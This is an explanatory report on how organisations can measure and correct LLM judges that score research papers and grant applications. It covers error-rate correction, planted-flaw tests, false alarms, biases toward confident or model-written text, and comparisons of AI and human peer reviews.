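Those two rates often change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effects of such changes and of using a weak evaluator.

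The corrected score is less reliable when the evaluator is weak because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose passes are unrelated to the human decisions. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.60, J is 0.20, and the calibration set of 200 in the example would give a margin of about 37 points. Any mistake in the error rates also has a larger effect on the corrected score when J is smaller.

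Fiedler's clearest case compares two models' answers to biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8% correctly, a 4.8-point lead for Gemma. But the judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's, so its uncorrected verdicts put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers increased Qwen's false lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, and put Gemma's accuracy at 24%.

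Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. PPI++ with separate human labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true lead.

A funder could make the same mistake by measuring error rates on medical proposals and applying them to history ones, or by calibrating on human-written applications and then comparing them with AI-written ones. Fiedler recommends measuring both rates in each group and reporting J, and the difference in J between groups, with confidence intervals. Even that may not be enough, because on maths questions the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead when the models were almost exactly tied.

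Correction sometimes produces an impossible result. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero because the estimate of specificity came from only three examples. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used error rates from a whole test set to correct seven judges' accuracy on that set and on four types of error within it, and 30 of the 35 corrected figures were above 100%. They attribute this to the four types being easier than the whole set, which can't be the full explanation because the overall figure was also above 100% for five of the judges. An organisation that gets such a result should find out why instead of rounding it to 0 or 100%.

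### Judges that approve too readily

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours of new work, and found about 7.5% of the comments invalid.

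Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, so no vote among them could have rejected those comments.

The researchers tried several ways of estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table gives the largest error for any of the six models, except in the last row, which averages the errors on models left out of the calibration:

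| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing missing outputs | 4.8 |
| Rejection by any four judges, after repair | 2.8 |
| Regression with five human-checked models | 1.2 |

Majority voting looks worse in the second row than it is, because almost 10% of the judges' outputs were missing or in the wrong format. Repairing most of them removed two thirds of the error. An organisation should fix such problems before it tries statistical correction.

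The minority veto works because these judges rarely reject anything, so four rejections are strong evidence of a problem. But the best number of votes was chosen using the human labels. A veto would also make the results worse with judges that are too strict, as many essay-scoring models are.

The regression uses the same equation as the pass-rate correction. It estimates the error rates of all 14 judges and the true validity rates of all 14 writers by finding the values that best fit the observed pass rates while staying close to the human labels. Without any human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. Human checks of one model's outputs were enough to match the veto, and checks of five models' outputs reduced the error to 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer, which held well enough here but failed badly in Fiedler's biology test.

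### Correct totals and wrong decisions

The veto's total was accurate even though it made many wrong decisions. It passed 95.5% of the valid comments but caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones. If 92.5 of every 100 comments are valid, it rejects about 4 valid comments and passes about 5 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, so it passes 93.5 comments, one more than the number of valid comments, but students still receive the invalid ones.

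Likewise, the correction shows that about 500 of the 1,000 applications should pass, rather than 600, but not which ones. Of the 600 that the evaluator passed, 150 should have failed, and of the 400 it failed, 50 should have passed. If the funder rejected 100 of the 600 at random to bring the total down to 500, about 75 of those rejected would be applications that its own reviewers would have passed. To find the wrong decisions, the funder needs more information about individual applications, usually from people reading them.

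## Testing for missed flaws and irrelevant influences

Agreement statistics and calibration cannot reveal a flaw that the human reviewers and the evaluator both miss. A funder can find out what its evaluator misses by changing only one thing in a document and comparing the evaluator's responses to the two versions. If the edit creates a flaw, the evaluator should report it. If the edit changes something irrelevant, such as the name of the applicant's university, the score should stay the same. The funder made the edit, so it knows the right answer without asking a reviewer.

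Agreement on unedited documents is a poor guide to the results of these tests. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, compared a simple classifier, which used word frequencies and features such as length, with a small language model trained to predict which papers ICLR accepts. On 198 papers, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.72. The researchers then had another model rewrite single paragraphs to be more convincing without changing the facts, and checked which rewrites of each paper raised each score. The two scorers' responses to the rewrites had an average correlation of −0.01. The changes in score were small, and two scorers have no particular reason to agree about edits that shouldn't matter, but these two ranked whole papers similarly while responding to different things in them.

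### How to run a planted-flaw test

To test whether an evaluator checks sample sizes, a funder could use proposals like the reading study in the earlier example:

1. Choose proposals that people have checked and found sound on this criterion.
2. Copy each proposal and plant one flaw. For example, change "we will recruit 200 pupils" to "we will recruit 20 pupils", but leave in the calculation showing that the study needs 200. A careful reader can then find the error from the document alone.
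3. Ask someone else to confirm that the flaw is real and that the edit hasn't left clumsy wording that draws attention to it.
4. Run the evaluator several times on the edited copy and on the original, separately and with the same settings.
5. Count a catch only if the review identifies the planted flaw. A lower score or a general complaint about the methods isn't enough.
6. Count how often the evaluator makes the same complaint about the originals. These are false alarms.

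Suppose the evaluator reports the flaw in 30 of 40 edited copies, a detection rate of 75%. With only 40 copies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The evaluator also flags the sample size in 12 of the 40 originals, a false-alarm rate of 30%. If one in ten of 1,000 real applications has this flaw, then at these rates the evaluator will flag 75 of the 100 flawed applications and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Only 22% of its flags will be right, which the funder could not have learned from the edited copies alone.

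Models can do most of the editing of test documents, but people need to check the results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt was useless because the errors were so basic that current models caught them easily, so Litvak had to write subtler ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a model insert contradictions into conference papers. Human raters thought that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, which may make them easier to spot than real mistakes.

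*Tampered ML* (2026) pairs sound experiment designs with damaged copies and checks for cues that would reveal which copy is damaged. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) audited 40 of its planted errors by hand, ten of each type. A funder could do a similar audit in an afternoon or two.

### What evaluators find and miss

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran one of the few tests that cover both planted errors and false alarms. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and planted 357 errors of four types:

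- citations, such as reversing what a cited paper concluded;
- numbers, such as percentages that add up to more than 100;
- maths, such as a flipped sign;
- general problems, from typos to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper.

The table shows the percentage of errors that some of the twelve tested systems found. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions. The first five numeric columns are for astrophysics.

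| System | Citations | Numbers | Maths | General | All | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
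| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

With the same short prompt, the best and worst of the three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points. The long prompt narrowed the gap, mainly by helping the weaker models. (The margins of error are 5 to 9 points for most totals and much wider for single types. A panel of models decided whether each review had found each error, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.)

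Skepthical, the researchers' own system, runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations and opens the cited papers. That last check made the biggest difference in astrophysics. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that could also download papers, found 26.7% of the citation errors with the long prompt and, according to its logs, never opened a cited paper. A funder that wants an evaluator to check something outside the document should require the check rather than just allow it.

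In machine learning the advantage disappeared, probably because the models had already been trained on the cited work. With a shorter version of the long prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% in astrophysics, nearly matching Skepthical, so a funder may not need such an elaborate system.

OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost no errors, even in machine learning, the field it was trained on. Its size may be the main reason, but a model can evidently learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find errors.

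#### Missing information

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71 of 100, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Running the same model three times didn't find more errors, but combining all the systems raised the total to 93. Panels of different models may therefore be more useful for finding flaws than for scoring, where the models often make the same mistakes.

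The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results. A funder can reduce this problem by giving the evaluator a list of required items and asking about each one separately.

Combining systems also combines their mistakes. The eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, about 364 per paper including duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were correct.

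#### Main claims and small details

An error in a paper's main claim matters more than one in a minor setting. To measure how central each error was, Teo and colleagues had a model map each of 257 papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods. They then inserted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim, each in a separate copy of a paper. A contradiction of the main claim itself had a distance of 0, and one in a result that directly supported the claim had a distance of 1.

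Their own review system found more than 70% of the contradictions at distance 0, about four times as many as the next best system. It had four attempts at each paper, and a contradiction counted as found if any attempt caught it. Every system found a smaller share of the contradictions as the distance grew. This pattern suits funding decisions, but a review that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the details are correct.

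The same system did much worse on real errors. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, it raised a problem similar to the stated mistake in 26% of cases and exactly that mistake in 16%. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical maths and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, so the drop isn't only due to the errors being real. Even so, a funder shouldn't expect the detection rate for planted flaws to hold for real flaws in applications.

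Reasoning errors are also hard to find. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports results for seven systems on 115 papers, each with one logical error planted in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned 27% of the errors.

### Damaged grant proposals

Funders keep applications confidential, so few researchers can test evaluators on them. For *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) obtained six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British funder. They damaged the applications in 42 ways, for example by inflating the budget, removing key staff, shortening the timetable or deleting the explanations of acronyms. To test fit with the funding call, they edited the call instead of the application.

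GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, then reviewed the damaged applications in three ways. It read the whole application at once, reviewed it section by section, or acted as a "council" of five personas, including a cost analyst and a sceptic, whose reviews it ranked and merged. Three other models judged whether each review had identified the damage.

Overall, the reviews detected 21.2% of the planted flaws. These are the rates by type, calculated from the published counts with half credit for partial catches:

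| What the researchers damaged | Whole application | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Competency of the team | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

Reviewing by section worked best for every type, much as splitting the work helped AAAI's system. The council used far more computation than the single review of the whole application but did no better.

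None of the systems ever detected a missing explanation of an acronym. Thorne and colleagues suggest that models infer the meaning from context. An evaluator that misses this small fault might still judge the research well, but it won't warn applicants about gaps it fills in. Experienced reviewers in the same study often complained about unclear writing.

The section-by-section reviews also gave scores about 1.2 points lower on the six-point scale. Thorne and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a more critical and accurate reviewer. But the reviewer could also be complaining more about everything, in which case some of its complaints would match the planted flaw by chance. Counting how often the same complaints came up for the undamaged applications would distinguish these explanations, but the main results don't include those counts.

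The scores were too noisy to show most flaws. When the model read the whole application, repeated scores for the same version had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. In a single run, this variation would hide a flaw that should lower the score by half a point. Reviewing by section reduced the standard deviation to 0.7.

The study used six applications from one computer science department and a model well below the current best, so its rates don't predict how a new model would do. But a funder could copy the method using a few of its own applications.

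### False alarms on sound documents

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their systems on the unedited papers and checked the complaints. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of the complaints were clearly false for every system except two small models trained for reviewing. In machine learning, between 11.5% and 22.7% were clearly false for the three leading models with the long prompt. Complaints about maths were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints.

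These percentages can mislead because they depend on how many complaints the evaluator makes in total. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints about the machine learning papers, and 12 were false. With the long prompt it made 69, and 9 were false. The share of false complaints rose from 9% to 13%, even though the number of false complaints fell. An organisation should therefore also report the number of false complaints per document. If any serious complaint can lead to rejection, it also needs to know what share of sound documents receive at least one.

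*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a much worse result from asking three open-weight models whether full-text articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of the articles, and GPT-OSS-120B flagged over 90% in six of the journals. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal.

Published papers do contain errors, and many would benefit from another revision, so publication alone can't prove a complaint wrong. But a check of 30 articles turned up only two plausible cases, both too complex to be sure about. Even if both were real, the rate would be 7%, with a plausible range of about 1 to 22%, far below 90%.

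The objection is stronger when an evaluator recommends "major revision" than when it claims a clear error, because how much revision a paper needs depends on the journal's standards and there may be no right answer. It's therefore better to count specific, checkable complaints than harsh verdicts. An evaluator that recommends major revision for nearly every document is also of little use for choosing between them, even if each recommendation is justified.

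Comparing each edited document with its own original avoids part of the problem, because any existing faults are in both versions and can't explain a difference in the evaluator's responses.

### Author prestige, figures and an instruction to verify

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, review different versions of 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Some versions named no authors, some listed the authors as working at famous universities, and others listed them at invented institutions with modest names. The models received the text with or without the figures. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and, in some prompts, told the models to cross-check numbers and figures.

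| Change | Effect on the score out of 10 | Effect on detection of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Famous university instead of no name | +0.01 for Qwen, +0.02 for Pixtral | None beyond chance |
| Unknown institution instead of no name | −0.05 for Qwen, −0.03 for Pixtral | None beyond chance |
| Figures added to the text | +0.5 to +0.9 for Qwen, +0.1 to +0.2 for Pixtral | Fell from 11% to 6% for Qwen and from 18% to 14% for Pixtral |
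| Instruction to verify | Not tested on unedited papers | Rose from 12.1% to 22.2% for the two models together |

The result for author prestige offers little reassurance, because these models hardly changed their scores for anything. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Given only the text, both models gave all three groups between 7.0 and 7.2. An evaluator that gives every paper a 7 will pass any test for irrelevant influences. A funder should therefore give weight to passing such a test only if the evaluator's scores also fall when someone plants a serious flaw in a paper.

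Alharbi notes that earlier studies of model reviewers found a bias towards prestigious affiliations. If the criteria allow it, a funder can easily remove names from applications before the evaluator sees them. A funder that has to judge the team can swap the institutions and check whether the score changes.

The figures led to further errors. Neither model reliably checked a claim against the figure that contradicted it, and half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model hadn't received. Newer models handle images better, but an organisation should confirm this on its own charts before using an evaluator to comment on them.

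The instruction to verify seems worth including because it is easy to add and nearly doubled detection. However, Alharbi used it only on papers with planted errors, so the study can't show whether it also produced more false alarms.

### Confident and cautious writing

Applicants differ in how boldly they write, and a funder presumably doesn't want to reward boldness. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) reports an early experiment with pairs of abstracts in which GPT-4 was swayed by bombastic language in the weaker abstract but not by author identities.

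Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, tested this on a much larger scale. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 in a confident style and a cautious one, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. "Poses a clear methodological challenge" in one version became "appears challenging" in the other. Six models then scored each version separately, with 4.5 out of 10 as the threshold for acceptance. These are the results for four of them:

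| Model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores, confident and cautious | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

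The other two models also preferred the confident versions, but they accepted nearly every paper, so few decisions changed.

Some decisions would have changed anyway, because scores vary between runs. Another pair of rewrites in the same study gives an idea of how many. These rewrites imitated differences between native and non-native English without adding grammatical mistakes, and none of the models showed a significant preference. Claude Sonnet still accepted 7.5% of papers only in the native version and 8.5% only in the non-native one. Those rates are nearly equal, unlike the 21.0% and 2.8% for the earlier pair. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore gives a more useful measure of the effect, which for the earlier pair is about 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 5 for GPT-5.5.

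The researchers also checked that their test could detect a preference for native-sounding English. When they told three of the models to put substantial weight on linguistic style, all three clearly favoured the native versions. This result makes the lack of a preference under the normal prompt much more believable. Few studies that report no bias include a check like this.

It's less certain that the confident and cautious versions had the same content. The originals had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The cautious versions also scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency. A reviewer could reasonably treat so much extra hedging as a weaker claim. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them, so the effect seems to be mostly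 a penalty for heavy hedging.

Claude Sonnet had the largest imbalance in decisions even though its scores on the original papers matched human scores at least as well as human reviewers matched each other (0.882 against 0.835 on the researchers' measure of alignment). No human reviewers scored the rewritten papers, so we don't know whether people would have shown the same preference.

### Papers written by models

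An evaluator might also favour text that resembles its own. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) compared 100 human papers submitted to ICLR with 100 papers on the same topics written by a system based on DeepSeek. Three models reviewed both sets in a simulated conference. GPT-5.5 gave the model-written papers an average score of 5.77 out of 10 and accepted 56% of them, compared with 5.44 and 47% for the human papers. The other two models had smaller gaps in average score but larger gaps in acceptance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 71% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 71% and 47%.

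The model-written papers reported experiments that nobody had run. To save money, the system predicted the results, and the researchers made sure only that the claimed improvements were no larger than those in the matching human-written paper. All three reviewers still preferred these papers on average.

To compare the reviewers with people, Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the reviewers had favoured the model-written paper most. Two people judged each pair without knowing who or what had written the papers. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%. This is fairly weak evidence, because the split was 17 judgments to 10, with three ties, and 27 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also makes disagreement with people more likely, because some of those gaps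 will be due to chance.

The papers also differed in content, so the comparison can't show that the reviewers liked the writing itself. A smaller experiment tested this more directly by having a model polish 40% of the text of human papers while keeping the results the same. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Part of the increase may be fair if the polished papers were clearer, but nobody asked human reviewers whether they were.

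Li and colleagues also found that papers exposing risks or failures of existing models scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even though the two groups were matched on their real human scores. A funder that supports critical or safety research could reject good proposals for this reason, and would discover the problem only by comparing the evaluator's errors across topics.

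In the German legal study, the judge agreed with people less on model-written answers, so a funder's evaluator may also treat model-written text differently. The funder can test this by having a model polish some applications, then comparing how much the polishing raises the scores given by the evaluator and by human reviewers. If it raises the evaluator's scores more, applicants who write without AI are at a disadvantage.

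Text in a document can also improperly influence an evaluator. Teo and colleagues confirmed this weakness in current review systems, so an organisation should test for it before relying on the results.

### A set of tests

An organisation can run each of the following tests on a few dozen of its own documents. It should compare the change in score with the normal variation between repeated runs.

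| Edit | Expected result | What a failure implies |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a document that people have found sound | No serious complaint that turns out to be false | People must check the evaluator's complaints before acting on them |
| Change a number so that it contradicts another part of the document | The review identifies the contradiction | The evaluator can't replace a check of the figures by a person or a program |
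| Delete something the criteria require, such as a sample-size calculation | The review says that it is missing | The evaluator needs a separate yes-or-no question for each required item |
| Reverse a main conclusion | The review identifies the error and the score falls | The evaluator isn't fit to screen documents |
| Misstate what a cited source found | The review identifies the error | The evaluator isn't opening the sources, or isn't reading them carefully |
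| Make a claim in the text contradict a figure | The review identifies the contradiction | The organisation should ignore the evaluator's comments on figures |
| Swap the applicant's institution for a more or less famous one | The score stays the same | The organisation should hide names, or leave judgments of the team to people |
| Make the tone more confident or cautious without changing the claims | The score stays the same | The evaluator rewards boldness |
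| Have a model polish the text without changing the content | The score rises no more than human reviewers' scores do | Applicants who write without AI are at a disadvantage |

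## Results on research papers, grant applications and student writing

Models have done better at commenting on real documents than at scoring them. In several recent studies, readers preferred a model's review of a research paper to a human one, while models' scores for grant applications agreed only weakly with reviewers' scores. Good performance at one task is therefore little evidence that a model will do well at the other.

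### Comments on research papers

#### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest live use of model-written reviews so far is at AAAI's 2026 conference, where all 22,977 papers that entered full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members could read it when they decided which papers to advance, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

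After the five stages described earlier, the system merged its findings into a draft, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and missing details, and revised it. The organisers inspected the output for the first 30% of papers by hand before running the rest. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the system wrote all the reviews in less than a day for less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

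In the planted-error test described earlier, the finished reviews caught 63.9% of the errors, up from 42.9% with a single prompt. The system improved on the single prompt for all five criteria. It did best on errors of correctness (76%, up from 61%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%, up from 26%). No human reviewers took part, so the test can't show whether the system finds more errors than people do.

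AAAI also invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, both AI and human, and received 5,834 responses. They rated their agreement with statements about each review from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. These are the differences that the organisers report:

| Quality of the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
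| Raises points the reader hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

AI reviews were therefore more likely to identify real errors, but also more likely to contain errors of their own. In written comments, the most frequent complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly, which is consistent with the weak result for significance in the planted-error test.

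Committee members saw AI and human reviews as complementary. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

The survey was voluntary, and people with strong feelings about AI, in either direction, had more reason to respond, so the respondents may not be typical. Authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, so they rated at most 2.5% of the 22,977 AI reviews.

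The mix of raters also differed between the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher raters in general, perhaps because some have just had a paper rejected, the overall averages would favour the AI reviews even if each group thought the two kinds were equally good. This can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members. But the AI reviews couldn't recommend rejection, which gave authors another reason to prefer them.

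#### King and Worthington's comparison

AAAI's reviewers were mostly unpaid, and each had several papers to review. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with much stronger human reviews. These came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a draft before its author submits it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

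The study covers 124 manuscripts, mainly in the social sciences, and 134 human reviews, because ten manuscripts had two. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript in two set-ups. The first used the same instructions the human reviewers got and no tools. The second used a purpose-written prompt and web search, which the model used about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews of each manuscript in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows these results alongside a check of the reviews' claims, using counts from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

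| Measure | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won, with GPT-5.5 as judge | 132 of 134 | 0 of 134 |
| Pairs won, with former editors as judges | 26 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Claims that the manuscript contradicted | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) | 152 of 956 (15.9%) |

In the other two pairs, GPT-5.5's choice changed when the order of the reviews changed. (One figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins instead of 132, without explanation.) GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. In King and Worthington's main results, the AI review won at least 87% of pairs in every area with every judge.

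The last row of the table is for the set-up without tools, so the low error rate didn't depend on web searches. The AI reviews' rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. However, the check counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that nobody could verify from the manuscript stayed in the total as if they were correct. If one kind of reviewer made more of these claims, for example by referring to other research, its measured error rate would be too low.

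#### Whether a model can judge the reviews

King and Worthington took several precautions in case the judge model favored text written by another model. The judge came from a different company than the AI reviewer, and it determined which areas applied to each manuscript before it received either review. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and repeated the comparison. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in that test and when only reviews of similar length were compared.

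GPT-5.5 originally made its overall choice from the two reviews alone, so it could have favored criticism that sounded good but didn't fit the paper. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when a later check included the full manuscript.

These checks make it unlikely that style or length explains the result, but GPT-5.5 and Claude could still share a preference for certain features in a review, such as a long list of specific fixes, that an expert in the field might not value. The editors picked the human review in 4 of 30 judgments, while GPT-5.5 never consistently picked it in 134 pairs. Four human wins out of 30 would have been very unlikely if the editors had shared GPT-5.5's preferences exactly, so GPT-5.5 probably exaggerates the size of the advantage,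 although the editors agreed with it about the direction.

With only 30 judgments, the editors' true rate of preferring AI reviews could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and the range should be wider because three people made all the choices. The editors also hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell which review looked more thorough and constructive, but not whether its main criticism was right.

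In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) reports further objections from other researchers that almost all the manuscripts were quantitative and that the editors may not have known the fields they were judging. A humanities funder would therefore have good reason to want its own comparison. Erz also credits the paper with a wide range of checks and agrees that models are excellent at reviewing papers.

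King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer. That is a conflict of interest, though the result hardly flatters the service, whose paid reviewers lost.

King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers, which is a larger gap in the evidence. An author might ignore most of a thorough review, or fix twenty small things and leave the main weakness alone. A journal could test this by randomly assigning authors AI or human reviews, then asking people who don't know which kind each author received to rate the revised papers.

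The study also covers only one of reviewers' two jobs, because rapidPeer tells them to help the author and not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Turner argues that, given the results, limiting AI to a supporting role in improving papers looks too conservative, but that an accountable person should still decide what to publish.

#### Why other comparisons disagree

Two other studies from 2026 compared AI and human reviews of manuscripts sent to medical journals, and reached opposite conclusions. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were AI-written. They rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

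The two studies' results don't have to conflict, because the studies measured different things and used different models, prompts and human reviewers. A review that raises fewer kinds of points can still impress an editor if it explains them clearly and suggests how to fix the problems.

Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge each criticism in a set of reviews separately, instead of comparing whole reviews at a glance. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is much lower than King and Worthington's result, but it compares the model with the best human reviewer of each paper, which is a harder test than a comparison with a typical one. If a paper has three human reviewers and a model is exactly as good as they are, the model will come first only a quarter of the time. The 48.6% rate therefore suggests that GPT-5.2 was better than a typical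 reviewer, though the best human reviewer still beat it on just over half of the papers.

CMU's figures for its own reviewing tool also show how much the number of comments matters. The tool wrote 4.7 comments per paper with a precision (the share of comments that met the benchmark's standard) of 95.5%. A competing tool wrote 18.6 per paper with a precision of 57.6%. The first tool therefore produced about 4.5 good comments per paper, while the second produced about 10.7 good ones and eight bad ones. An author revising a draft might prefer the second tool, but a panel with 300 applications to discuss would probably prefer the first.

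### Scores for research papers

A reviewer who writes useful comments on every paper may still be unable to tell a good paper from an excellent one. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* tested this on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had chosen 100 of them for talks, accepted 100 as posters and rejected 100. The researchers matched the three groups by topic, removed any sign of the decision from the files and switched off web search. Three models then reviewed each paper once. These are the median scores out of 10:

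| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of the human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. The human reviewers' scores clearly separated posters from talks, but none of the models' scores did so by more than chance would explain.

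The models were also less reliable than the medians suggest. The paper's test statistics imply how often a randomly chosen accepted paper scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. The rate was about 75% for Claude, 79% for GPT-5.4, 69% for Gemini and 92% for the human reviewers. (I get these rates by assuming 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, because the published p-values fit those numbers and not the 200 and 100 that the paper states.)

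The comparison unfairly favors the human reviewers, because the conference used their scores to make its decisions. Their scores were also averaged across several reviewers, which allows values such as 5.33, while each model gave each paper a single score. Averaging several runs of a model might have separated some of the tied papers, but the researchers didn't try it.

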